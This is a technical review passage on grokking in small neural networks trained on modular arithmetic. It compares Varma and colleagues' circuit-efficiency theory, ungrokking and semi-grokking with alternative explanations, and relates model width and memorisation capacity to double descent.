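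The critical dataset size should not depend on the strength of weight decay, $\alpha$, provided there is some weight decay. Weight decay multiplies the penalty on both circuits by $\alpha$, so tripling $\alpha$ triples the penalty for every division between them, and the same division still has the lowest penalty. Stronger weight decay does make the final logits smaller and may change how long grokking takes. The prediction assumes that the circuit with the lower penalty at large logits also has the lower penalty at small ones, which the theorem ensures by giving both circuits the same $\kappa$. If their logits grew with norm at different rates, changing $\alpha$ could move the threshold. Since the power law itself looks doubtful, the prediction could easily have failed.

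### Efficiency in trained networks

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions, mainly on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. The most basic is that memorisation becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalisation does not.

Testing this requires networks that contain only one of the circuits. To isolate memorisation, the researchers gave the training pairs completely random labels and attributed the whole norm to storing them. To isolate generalisation, they trained on large parts of the table and checked that the cosine pattern of the addition algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the seed, the dataset size and the weight decay, then sorted the runs into six groups by the size of the correct answer's logit. Within each group, memorising networks had larger norms when trained on more examples, but the norm of generalising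 networks did not depend on dataset size.

The trend is clear, but the scatter is large. Some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones. The raw data for generalising networks showed no visible link between larger norms and larger logits. The expected relationship appeared only between runs with the same seed and dataset size. The researchers suspect that the random starting weights lead to different versions of each circuit, for instance with different key frequencies, and that these versions differ in efficiency.

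Two features of the design limit the result. Random labels lack the regularities of a real addition table, so using them probably overstates how inefficient memorisation is. The generalising networks were trained on large datasets, but the crossing occurs at small dataset sizes, so the result depends on the flat line continuing into a range where networks with only the generalising circuit are hard to obtain.

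The researchers also followed both circuits through a single ordinary run. They counted the part of the logits that matched the cosine pattern as generalising and the rest as memorising. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the norm was at its highest. By about step 1,500, the generalising part gave the correct answer a larger logit than the memorising part did. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

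Between steps 200 and 1,500, however, both parts grew while the norm fell, so neither was yet growing at the other's expense. Weight decay may have been removing weights that neither circuit used. The measure is also biased. It counts some of the memorising circuit's output as generalising, because both circuits favour the same answers on training examples.

### Ungrokking

The reversal mentioned at the start of this section is called ungrokking, in which a network that has grokked stops generalising when training continues on too small a dataset. If the critical dataset size exists, ungrokking should happen below it. Memorising the remaining examples then takes less parameter norm than generalising, so gradient descent should shift norm back to the memorising circuit.

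Varma and colleagues first trained networks on the complete addition table, where they reached 100% accuracy, and then continued training on a small part of it. The final test accuracy drops sharply from high to near zero as that part gets smaller. The curves of accuracy against size are almost the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. One set of runs used seven dataset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, so the networks that lost the rule still answered the remaining pairs correctly in some other way.

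Nine other tasks, drawn from modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, gave similar results after 100,000 steps of training on a reduced dataset. Test accuracy often dropped to nearly 0%. On most of these tasks, the transition occurred at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data, but here every remaining example came from the original training set, and the rule still answered all of them correctly. This result is hard to reconcile with several other explanations of grokking. If the delay were only the time needed to find a good representation of the numbers, a network that already had one should keep it. If training moved randomly among solutions until it found the rule, it might later lose the rule, but this should also happen on an unchanged dataset.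 A member of Varma's team wrote that it did not happen in their experiments, even when they trained for much longer than grokking had taken.

The theory predicts that a threshold exists but not where it lies, as Varma acknowledged to Filan. The threshold also varies with the starting weights. Ungrokking runs, which start from a network that already generalises, ended at around 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a run from random starting weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds. At small dataset sizes, the ungrokking runs ended with lower training loss than the runs from random weights, so they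 are probably closer to the optimum that the theorem describes.

The transition is also less abrupt up close. Across the ungrokking runs, test accuracy rose smoothly with dataset size, and some runs ended with intermediate accuracy. The ratio of the generalising part of the correct logit to the memorising part also rose steadily, across six orders of magnitude. This increase fits the idea of a mixture, but it is much larger than in the rough calculation above, which gives a rise of less than fourfold between 390 and 1,494 pairs. A value of $\kappa$ close to 2 would make the calculated rise much steeper, and the biased measure may exaggerate the observed one.

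### Weight decay and data limits in other experiments

Other researchers have found that the strength of weight decay matters a good deal, but most of these results concern how long a network takes to generalise, which the theory allows to vary. For example, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured the share of runs that grok within a limited time. He fine-tuned a transformer with only 11,856 weights on modular arithmetic, mostly for 1,200 to 1,500 passes through the training set. As he raised the weight decay, the share of successful runs rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero. The share may have risen because runs with weak decay needed more time to grok. But if stronger decay always speeds up grokking, the time limit cannot explain the fall to zero.

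*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) suggests what may go wrong there. It reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, all trained on the same 368 of the 529 pairs but with different learning rates and weight decays. Some runs memorised, some grokked, some never fitted the training set, and others fitted it and then lost the fit. In one such loss, with about ten times the weight decay of a run that grokked, training accuracy reached 94.8% and ended at 20.4%. These networks used squared error instead of cross-entropy, so the comparison with Varma and colleagues is loose. Still, a comparison between two circuits that both fit the training set cannot apply where weight decay is too strong for the network to fit it, so the threshold can be independent of weight decay only over a middle range.

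The smallest dataset on which researchers see grokking, often called the "critical" size, also depends on how long they train. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put the limit for modular addition and subtraction at about 25% of all pairs. With 20% of the pairs modulo 107, roughly 2,290 examples, their networks did not generalise in 30,000 iterations. But when they trained a network to match the output probabilities of another that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113, it generalised quickly from the same 20%.

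This may still be consistent with the theory, because Varma and colleagues estimate the critical dataset size at below 1,500 pairs, about 12% of their table. At 20%, the generalising circuit may well have been the more efficient one already, and the second network's help may only have saved time. It is harder to explain why the weight norm kept rising in these networks as they generalised. Matching another network's probabilities changes the loss, so the theory's assumptions about how the two circuits compete no longer hold. But a falling norm cannot be a general requirement for generalisation, and Varma and colleagues call their explanation incomplete because networks can also grok without weight decay.

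### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. If training settles on only one of them, a run should either grok or not. If the optimum is a mixture, test accuracy should rise late and level off partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. In the lookup-table model, even a mixture would give a test accuracy of only 0% or 100%, apart from exact ties. Real networks can end in between because, as Varma explained to Filan, the generalising circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others, so it outweighs the memorised answers only on some inputs.

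Semi-grokking is hard to produce because the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size differs between seeds. Varma and colleagues therefore trained many networks slightly above the estimated critical size, hoping that in some of them an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one would make the two about equally efficient. They ran 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. Of the 200 runs, at least 6 clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training. One run shown in detail ended at 83% test accuracy, whereas reversing memorised pairs could explain only about 12–16% at these dataset sizes.

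Semi-grokking is much weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking. The theory allowed semi-grokking but did not strictly require it, so failing to find it would have been little evidence against the theory. Only about 3% of the runs showed it clearly, and the researchers looked for it in modular addition alone.

Those runs also may not have finished. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised completely. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers suggest that gradient descent had found a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn, and they guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, a plateau would be a temporary stage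 between one generalising circuit and a more efficient one, rather than the stable balance between memorising and generalising that the theory describes.

Averages over seeds cannot show whether individual runs semi-grok. Huang and colleagues, who also found that the threshold moved with model width, reported semi-grokking at 2,000 to 3,000 examples for networks of width 64. But each of their points is the mean of 11 runs, and a mean of 50% could also arise if half the runs generalised and half did not. Ootani found a similar pattern on a task with four inputs and ten possible answers. With 2,000 training examples, 4 of 10 runs grokked, and with 3,000 all 10 did, but individual runs were seldom in between. Changing the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which numbers are added, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs. A few isolated runs near a threshold are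 therefore weak evidence for a theory of where training ends.

Varma expects semi-grokking to be very rare outside such small tasks, because it requires two groups of circuits with nearly equal efficiency and no useful circuits between them. The sharpness of ordinary grokking also depends on this lack of intermediate circuits. Varma and colleagues point out that in language modelling, many kinds of circuit each contribute something, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic, and that they probably differ widely in speed and efficiency. Few of them would fit the training data perfectly on their own, so the definition of efficiency also becomes less clear.

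## Sudden generalisation without weight decay or without memorisation

Some networks grok without weight decay, including one that Power and colleagues trained for a million steps. The efficiency theory does not explain this, because a small parameter norm is an advantage only under weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but do not think it makes the explanation wrong. They speculate that gradient descent has some other tendency that also favours the generalising circuit, and that the speed of the changeover depends on the sum of this tendency and weight decay. If so, reducing weight decay would slow grokking without preventing it.

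This reply is hard to refute until researchers identify the other tendency. To confirm it, they would also have to show that the tendency acts like weight decay on its own. If the reply is right, a network that groks without weight decay should end up with larger logits relative to its parameter norm than it had when it memorised. It should also ungrok, perhaps more slowly, if training continues on too small a dataset.

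### A late switch from fixed to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without any preference for small norms. They start from the fact that a network whose weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$ behaves almost like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

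The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ gives how strongly each weight affects the output for the input $x$, and these effects serve as the network's features. In lazy training, the features stay fixed, so the network can only recombine those provided by its random starting weights, which may be enough to fit the training set. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features. Kumar and colleagues propose that in grokking, the network memorises during lazy training and generalises once training becomes rich.

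The paper's main example is a network with one hidden layer learning a quadratic function. Its starting features are mostly linear, so they suit the task badly. If the input has $D$ dimensions, a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalise, but a network that learns new features needs only on the order of $D$. Grokking is possible between these two numbers. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the test loss first rose while the network learned a useless linear function, then fell after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs as the neurons turned towards the relevant direction. A network trained on 50 examples never generalised, one trained on 120 grokked, and one trained on 500 generalised without the delay.

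In the key experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied how lazy the training was by multiplying the network's output by a constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features barely change. Adjusting this multiplier alone could lengthen or remove the delay before generalisation. It also affected the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer for modular addition, where raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay and raising the multiplier from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. Kumar and colleagues suspect that weight decay helps because it pushes the network out of lazy training. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialisation, which smaller starting weights or larger target values can correct.

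Kumar and colleagues accept that there is a fast and a slow way of fitting the data, but reject efficiency as the reason the network switches from one to the other. In their quadratic task, and in a small network that learned addition modulo 23, the norm rose as the network generalised. This shows that the norm need not fall, but it is only weak evidence against efficiency, which is about how much norm each circuit needs to produce the same logits. Without weight decay, nothing removes the random initial weights that neither circuit uses, so the total norm is a poor measure of what either circuit needs.

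Kumar and colleagues' own account also does not fully explain the best-studied case. The transformer's loss departed from that of its linear approximation early in training, but it still grokked later. They therefore call the switch from lazy to rich training a sufficient mechanism for grokking but not a necessary one.

### Early and late biases of gradient descent

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that such a switch can be sharp. They multiply the starting weights by a large factor $c$ and apply a small weight decay $\alpha$. While the weights are large, a tiny turn in their direction is enough to fit the training set, so training is lazy. Meanwhile weight decay shrinks them roughly as $c\,e^{-\alpha t}$. They reach an ordinary size, and lazy training ends, at about

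$$t \approx \frac{\ln c}{\alpha}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. For $c = 100$ and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, this gives about 46,000. Halving the weight decay doubles the wait, and so does raising $c$ to 10,000. The switch looks abrupt because it takes up a small part of this long wait.

In one of their tests, the network had to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted the given entries in about ten steps with a solution that put zero everywhere else, which is almost literal memorisation. The test loss dropped only after about a million steps. With $c = 10$, $\alpha = 10^{-4}$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives a switch at about 230,000 steps, so it is a rough guide, as one would expect from a theorem about very large $c$.

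After the switch, training favours the smallest-norm weights that still give every training example a fixed margin (the correct answer's lead over the wrong ones). This criterion is very close to efficiency. The two theories differ mainly in why the better solution appears late. Lyu and colleagues attribute the delay to large starting weights, whereas Varma and colleagues think something else makes the generalising circuit slow to form in modular arithmetic.

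However, the solution with the smaller norm is not always the one that generalises. On one artificial task with 32 training examples, test accuracy reached 100% early in training and later fell to nearly 50%, although the training set never changed. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking". Varma and colleagues' theory allows the same outcome if the solution that generalises is learned faster but is less efficient.

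Their work also suggests what the unnamed tendency in Varma and colleagues' reply might be. Earlier theorems show that, for cross-entropy and similar losses, gradient descent drifts towards large margins for a given norm even without weight decay, though extremely slowly. In a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, test accuracy jumped at around ten million steps with weight decay. Without it, accuracy climbed gradually as training time $t$ went from $10^{10^2}$ to $10^{10^4}$. The researchers could reach such times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise describes the transition without weight decay as later and less sharp.

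The extra tendency probably exists, but in this form it is far too weak to explain a run that generalises within a million steps. Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate small to rule out regularisation from noise or instability. Generalisation might come sooner with a larger learning rate.

### When rounding errors stop the training

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that rounding errors in the softmax can reduce the gradient to zero, which explains why many networks without weight decay never generalise.

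In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a number smaller than $2^{-23}$, about one ten-millionth, to 1 leaves exactly 1. So once a wrong answer's logit is about 16 below the correct one, its exponential is too small to change the softmax's denominator. When this holds for every wrong answer, the computed probability of the correct answer is exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct logit receives no gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this "softmax collapse". Networks without weight decay run into it because, after fitting the training set, they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all their logits without changing any of their answers.

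They tested this on networks learning addition modulo 113 without regularisation. With enough data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in. With 64-bit arithmetic in the softmax, collapse came later and test accuracy rose higher. On a small enough dataset, collapse came before test accuracy began to rise. When the researchers deliberately zeroed the gradient from the correct answer, generalisation stopped in much the same way, so the missing gradient is a cause of the halt.

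This may explain why Power and colleagues saw grokking without regularisation in a million-step run, while Nanda and colleagues did not see it. Power and colleagues trained on half of their table, and Nanda and colleagues on only 30%. A larger training set is harder to memorise, which delays the collapse. The tasks also differed, so dataset size may not be the whole reason.

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the softmax's exponential with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With 40% of the addition table, networks that had been stuck at chance now grokked without regularisation, while their weight norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm, even with a loss closely related to cross-entropy. The higher norm alone does not show whether efficiency fell, because efficiency also depends on how much the logits rose. *What Can Grokking Teach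 Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between norm and delayed generalisation as unclear, which seems right.

StableMax, the replacement for softmax, affects more than rounding. Its loss also shrinks much more slowly as the logits grow, so the training examples provide a useful gradient for longer. Comparing 32-bit with 64-bit arithmetic therefore isolates the effect of softmax collapse better, but higher precision alone did not produce grokking on the smallest dataset.

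Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient that only scales the logits. Networks trained with it generalised quickly, without the long period of overfitting, so the scaling appears to cause much of the delay as well as the eventual collapse. Their account does not explain why the remaining gradient leads to the rule. A preference for efficient circuits could be the reason, so the two explanations are compatible.

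Another of their experiments fits the competition account rather well. They gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own input, which makes individual pairs harder to memorise. The task was still modular addition, but training and test accuracy now rose together, without the delay that occurs when the network memorises first.

### Delayed generalisation with nothing memorised

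The simplest counterexample to competition is a model in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) whose inputs are points on a line. Positive examples lie to the right of a gap around zero, and negative examples lie to the left. Training adjusts only the threshold between them, which starts too far to the right and moves towards the average of the training inputs.

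Training accuracy becomes perfect when the threshold passes the leftmost positive training example, but test accuracy becomes perfect only when the threshold enters the gap. Suppose the threshold starts at 1, the gap's right edge is at 0.1, the leftmost positive example is at 0.4 and the average is at 0.09. Without regularisation, the threshold passes that example at time 1.1 and enters the gap at time 4.5. The threshold slows as it approaches the average, so the delay can be arbitrarily long if the average lies just inside the gap.

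This model does not memorise and has no second circuit, but it shows only a mild form of grokking. With the exponentially distributed inputs that Žunkovič and Ilievski use, only 13% of test points are wrong in this example when training accuracy becomes perfect, whereas networks on modular arithmetic have near-chance test accuracy at that stage. The model also omits feature learning, which its authors consider crucial.

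Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a network can get stuck in a metastable state, which is stable against small changes even though a better state exists. Supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point, is an example. They study deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix. The rank of that matrix is the number of independent patterns the network uses to connect inputs with outputs. Their task contains two such patterns. A rank-1 network has learned only the stronger one, and a rank-2 network has learned both.

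For a network of three layers, the loss from one pattern is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12(s-\eta)^2 + \tfrac{3\alpha}{2}\,s^{2/3}$$

where $s$ is the strength the network gives the pattern, $\eta$ is its strength in the data and $\alpha$ is the weight decay. Near $s = 0$ the penalty rises very steeply, so a little of the pattern costs more than it saves. With $\eta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, for instance, the loss is 0.320 when the pattern is absent, rises to 0.326 at $s = 0.017$, and only then falls, reaching 0.233 at $s = 0.56$. A rank-1 network has to cross this small barrier to become rank-2. The random choice of training examples at each step makes the gradient noisy, and eventually the noise carries the network across.

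The penalty has the same form as the one Varma and colleagues assume for a circuit in a three-layer network. In their theory, a penalty of this form means that the more efficient circuit replaces the less efficient one completely. Here it also prevents a useful pattern from starting to develop.

Ersoy and Wiesner trapped networks by training them with strong weight decay, then reducing it. A network starting from random weights reached rank 2 in about 10 epochs. A network trapped at rank 1 needed about 5,500 epochs, and one trapped at rank 0 needed more than 10,000. In runs with five different learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly proportional to batch size divided by learning rate, as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts.

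In another run, they trained a network on only 25 examples, starting from the rank-1 state. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs. Then the network escaped to rank 2, and almost all of the gap closed abruptly. A linear network cannot memorise this noisy data, so a delayed, sudden improvement on unseen examples does not require memorisation.

The result is much weaker as an explanation of ordinary grokking. The networks were slow only because they started in a trap, and random starting weights did not lead into one. Their training error could not reach zero, so they never passed through the perfect fit that normally precedes grokking. Noise from random batches cannot be essential to grokking, since Lyu and colleagues saw it when every step used the whole training set. Weight decay creates the barrier, so this mechanism cannot explain grokking without weight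 decay. The exact barrier heights are also hard to trust, because the paper's formulas include a factor for depth in some places and omit it in others.

Physicists call a jump between two coexisting states a first-order transition. In a second-order transition, such as the one in Žunkovič and Ilievski's model, the measured quantity changes continuously but its rate of change is discontinuous at the critical point. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, classify grokking as first-order and connect it to a change in the network's internal representations. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Rubin and colleagues' model has one minimum for memorisation and another for generalisation, and the jump occurs when the two exchange stability. This is much closer to circuit competition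 than Ersoy and Wiesner's model, in which the two states are incomplete and complete versions of the same solution. However, Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues found no entropy barrier of the kind Rubin and colleagues proposed, and suggested a slow relaxation like that of glass instead.

First-order transitions typically show hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the system's starting state. Varma and colleagues found something similar when networks that had already learned the rule needed far fewer training pairs to reach the same test accuracy than a network starting from random weights. Two coexisting minima would explain this better than a single critical dataset size does, but unfinished training would also explain it.

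### Which explanations leave room for competition

Ungrokking distinguishes these accounts better than grokking does. A network can generalise late for many reasons, but few of them would also make it lose a rule that still fits every training example. The entries on ungrokking below are mostly inferences from each mechanism, because Varma and colleagues' study is the only one of these that examines ungrokking.

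| Account | Grokking without weight decay | Ungrokking |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues: efficiency | only with an additional tendency | predicted and observed |
| Kumar and colleagues: late feature learning | yes | no, since the features are already in place |
| Lyu and colleagues: early and late biases | yes, but extremely slowly | plausible with weight decay |
| Prieto and colleagues: rounding errors | yes, and explains many failures | no |
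| Žunkovič and Ilievski: moving threshold | yes | only a mild form |
| Ersoy and Wiesner: metastable states | no | not with a threshold independent of weight decay |

Late feature learning and circuit competition mostly describe the same process at different levels, with the first covering how freely the features change and the second what the network computes with them. But they give conflicting causes for the switch to generalisation. Kumar and colleagues can remove the delay by rescaling the output, which suggests that the speed of feature learning controls when a network generalises. However, their account doesn't explain why a network that has learned the right features loses them when training examples are removed, whereas circuit competition does.

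Lyu and colleagues' late bias gives a reason why a network that has generalised might return to memorising. If the smallest-norm solution for the reduced dataset is a memorising one, weight decay should pull the network towards it. This goes beyond what they proved, because their theorem starts from large initial weights rather than from a network that has already generalised.

In the threshold model, fewer examples make the average of the inputs more variable, so the threshold may move back out of the gap. Test accuracy would then fall, but usually not as far as in modular addition, where it falls to near zero. The problem with Ersoy and Wiesner's mechanism is that the strength of weight decay determines which of its states has the lower loss, whereas Varma and colleagues found almost the same ungrokking threshold at every strength they tried.

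Only the last two accounts involve no competition at all, and neither reproduces the full pattern seen in modular arithmetic. But they show that a delayed jump in test performance is poor evidence for two competing circuits unless researchers also find those circuits in the weights. The most useful next experiment for the efficiency theory would be to look for ungrokking without weight decay. StableMax networks would suit this experiment because they learn the rule without regularisation in an ordinary amount of training. If they kept the rule however long they were trained on a very small dataset, that would count against the second, similar tendency that Varma and colleagues propose.

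## Model size: capacity, double descent and late-appearing skills

Varma and colleagues studied the critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient, in transformers of a single width, 128. Huang and colleagues varied the width and found that the critical dataset size changes with it. They combined this result with memorisation capacity, the amount of random data a network of a given size can store, to map how networks of different sizes behave on different amounts of data. The map offers an explanation of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models get larger.

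### How the threshold and the capacity change with width

Both measurements come from one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. To find the threshold, Huang and colleagues trained networks of seven widths from 32 to 64 on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 seeds for each combination. Every network fitted its training set within a few epochs, but the wider ones needed less data to generalise afterwards. Average test accuracy was nearly perfect with 3,000 pairs at width 64, but width 32 needed 4,000. With less data than that, each width had a range of about 1,000 pairs in which average accuracy was middling.

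The efficiency theory does not require the threshold to fall as width grows. A wider network might well need less norm for the same logits, but the threshold falls only if the extra width helps the generalising circuit more than the memorising one. Huang and colleagues did not compare the norms of the two circuits at different widths, so the theory is consistent with the falling threshold but does not yet explain it.

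To measure capacity, they gave random labels to all 12,769 pairs in the table, trained networks on all of them and recorded the share each network got right. Wider networks stored more pairs, and three seeds gave nearly the same result at each size.

These capacities are probably too high to compare directly with training set sizes. Both orders of a pair had the same random label, so the full table had only 6,441 independent labels, about half the number of pairs. A network that exploits this symmetry could get 3,000 pairs of the full table right by storing only about 1,500 labels. A random training set of 3,000 pairs includes both orders of relatively few pairs, so the network would have to store about 2,650 labels to fit it. Capacity should still rise with width, but the true curve probably lies below the measured one.

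### Four regimes

Since capacity rises with width and the critical dataset size falls, the two curves cross. Huang and colleagues distinguish four regimes around the crossing.

| Regime | Size of the training set | What happens in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | above the capacity | the network memorises part of the set, then training and test accuracy rise together | width 8, 3,000 pairs |
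| Ungrokking | below both the capacity and the critical size | the network memorises the whole set, and test accuracy stays near zero | width 32, 2,600 pairs |
| Semi-grokking | within the capacity, close to the critical size | test accuracy rises late to a middling level | width 32, 3,000 pairs |
| Grokking | above the critical size, within the capacity | test accuracy rises late to nearly 100% | width 64, 3,000 pairs |

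The name "ungrokking" is a little misleading here, because these networks start from random weights and never learn the rule. The proposed cause is the same as in Varma and colleagues' experiments.

In progression, the new regime, a network of width 8 is too small to memorise 3,000 answers, so memorising cannot bring its training loss close to zero. The remaining wrong answers keep producing a gradient, and the network can correct them by learning the rule, even without a preference for small weights. Consistent with this, the parameter norm rose in progression as the network began to generalise, whereas it fell in grokking. Progression was also less reliable. In five runs with width 8, the generalising circuit developed at very different speeds, and not every run showed the late rise in training accuracy.

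Huang and colleagues used test accuracy as a stand-in for the generalising circuit, so the regimes describe behaviour. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they write of an "interplay" between memorization and generalization instead of a competition between circuits, and "interplay" is closer to what they measured. Capacity alone does not determine whether a network memorises first, since Song and Ye found that models with spare capacity can still generalise immediately.

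### Double descent at a fixed amount of data

*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) describes double descent as a pattern in which test error first falls as parameters are added, then rises as the model becomes able to overfit. Test error can fall again beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model fits its training set perfectly. This second fall is puzzling if larger models simply overfit more.

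The map produces this pattern if the number of examples is below the crossing and only the width increases:

1. The smallest networks cannot store the training set. They are in progression, and at first, extra width helps them generalise.
2. Near the width at which the whole set fits into the network, memorising becomes possible and takes less norm than the rule. Test accuracy falls, perhaps to zero.
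3. With still more width, the critical dataset size drops to the number of examples and then below it. Test accuracy recovers through semi-grokking and grokking.

When the dataset is larger than at the crossing, any network wide enough to store every example has a critical dataset size below the number of examples. As width increases, networks go straight from progression to grokking, without a dip in test accuracy. Double descent should therefore disappear with enough data.

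Huang and colleagues checked this with 15 widths from 4 to 100, again with 11 seeds each. With 2,600 pairs, test accuracy rose at first and then fell to zero for widths 24 to 40. It recovered in wider networks, but even those of width 100 did not fully grok. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy only dipped between widths 28 and 36. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, it rose with width throughout. The map predicts this pattern, but seven of the 15 widths had already appeared in the experiment that located the threshold, so the new evidence comes mainly from the narrower networks.

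According to the map, a harder rule should also make double descent more pronounced. If the generalising circuit needs a larger norm, the critical dataset size rises at every width, and the crossing moves to larger datasets. To test this, Huang and colleagues replaced $a+b$ with $(a+b)^2$ modulo 113 and kept 3,000 pairs. The dip became clearer, and test accuracy was zero at width 24.

They assumed that squaring leaves the memorisation capacity unchanged, because the order of the two numbers still does not matter. But squares modulo 113 take only 57 values instead of 113, so specifying an answer takes about 5.8 bits instead of 6.8, and 3,000 squared sums contain about as much information as 2,560 ordinary ones. With 2,600 ordinary sums, accuracy was also zero at width 24, so the clearer dip may come partly from easier memorisation. It is also unclear how much harder squaring makes the rule,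 because the network treats the answers as arbitrary symbols, and squaring only gives the sums $s$ and $113-s$ the same symbol. A better test would use a task such as $a^2+ab+b^2$, which is symmetric but takes all 113 values.

An average over seeds can also dip without any decline in the networks that learn the task. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to count from one number to another, using 250 seeds for each size, and tested them on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. As width increased, average accuracy fell and then rose, because the share of successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, dipped. The average among successful runs improved steadily. The shallow dip with 3,000 addition pairs could have the same explanation. But with 2,600 pairs the average fell to zero, so no run at those widths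 learned the rule.

### Patterns that form at different speeds

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already argued that the two phenomena have a common cause. On their account, a network learns several patterns, or ways of classifying inputs, at different speeds. At time $t$, pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly with probability

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

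where $\gamma_i$ is the highest probability it reaches, $\alpha_i$ is its learning speed and $b_i$ is the time at which it grows fastest. Training accuracy is the probability that at least one pattern succeeds. Each pattern also has a score for how well it generalises, and test accuracy depends on the average score of the patterns that succeed in training.

Davies and colleagues model training with three patterns, a fast heuristic that generalises, a slightly slower pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalises well. If the heuristic is fairly good, test accuracy starts well, falls as the overfitting pattern develops, then recovers, which is double descent over training time. If the heuristic is poor and the slow pattern is perfect, the same model produces grokking. Real networks trained on division modulo 97 learn such a heuristic early, namely that zero divided by anything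 is zero. This raises test accuracy slightly above chance before overfitting lowers it again.

In this model, Davies and colleagues assume which pattern wins the competition. If the overfitting pattern has a generalisation score of 0, the slow one has a score of 1, and both classify every training example correctly, averaging their scores would give a test accuracy of 50%. To get 100%, Davies and colleagues have to mark the slow pattern as preferred, so that only its score counts. They attribute this preference to the network's inductive biases but don't derive it.

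Davies and colleagues also propose that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. To test this, they trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose sharply around the width at which the networks fitted the training set, and then fell again. Test accuracy became high only at widths well beyond those needed for high training accuracy, an effect they call "model-wise grokking".

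Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with small training sets but not with large ones. Their map accounts for this difference, whereas Davies and colleagues' model does not treat dataset size separately. Huang and colleagues also consider the equivalence of model size and training time unverified. The norm moves in opposite directions in progression and grokking, which suggests that one mechanism does not explain both.

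Efficiency under weight decay does not easily explain Davies and colleagues' result, however. Their weight decay was typically 0.00001, compared with 1.0 in Varma and colleagues' standard runs. If the training program multiplied this by the learning rate of 0.001, as common software does, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 0.4% in 400,000 steps. In that case, something other than weight decay must have favoured the rule in the wider networks.

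Double descent and grokking can also be connected without reference to circuits. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, test error in both cases keeps falling past the point where the model fits the training data perfectly, while a measure of the model's effective complexity diverges between training and test inputs.

### Why the thresholds disagree

Varma and colleagues estimate the critical dataset size for addition modulo 113 at below 1,500 pairs, while Huang and colleagues put it at about 3,000 for width 64. The estimates differ partly because of how the threshold is defined. Huang and colleagues chose the top of the range of dataset sizes that give intermediate accuracy, where generalisation becomes almost complete. Two equally efficient circuits should produce intermediate accuracy, so defining the threshold as the point of equal efficiency would place it between 2,000 and 3,000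 pairs for width 64.

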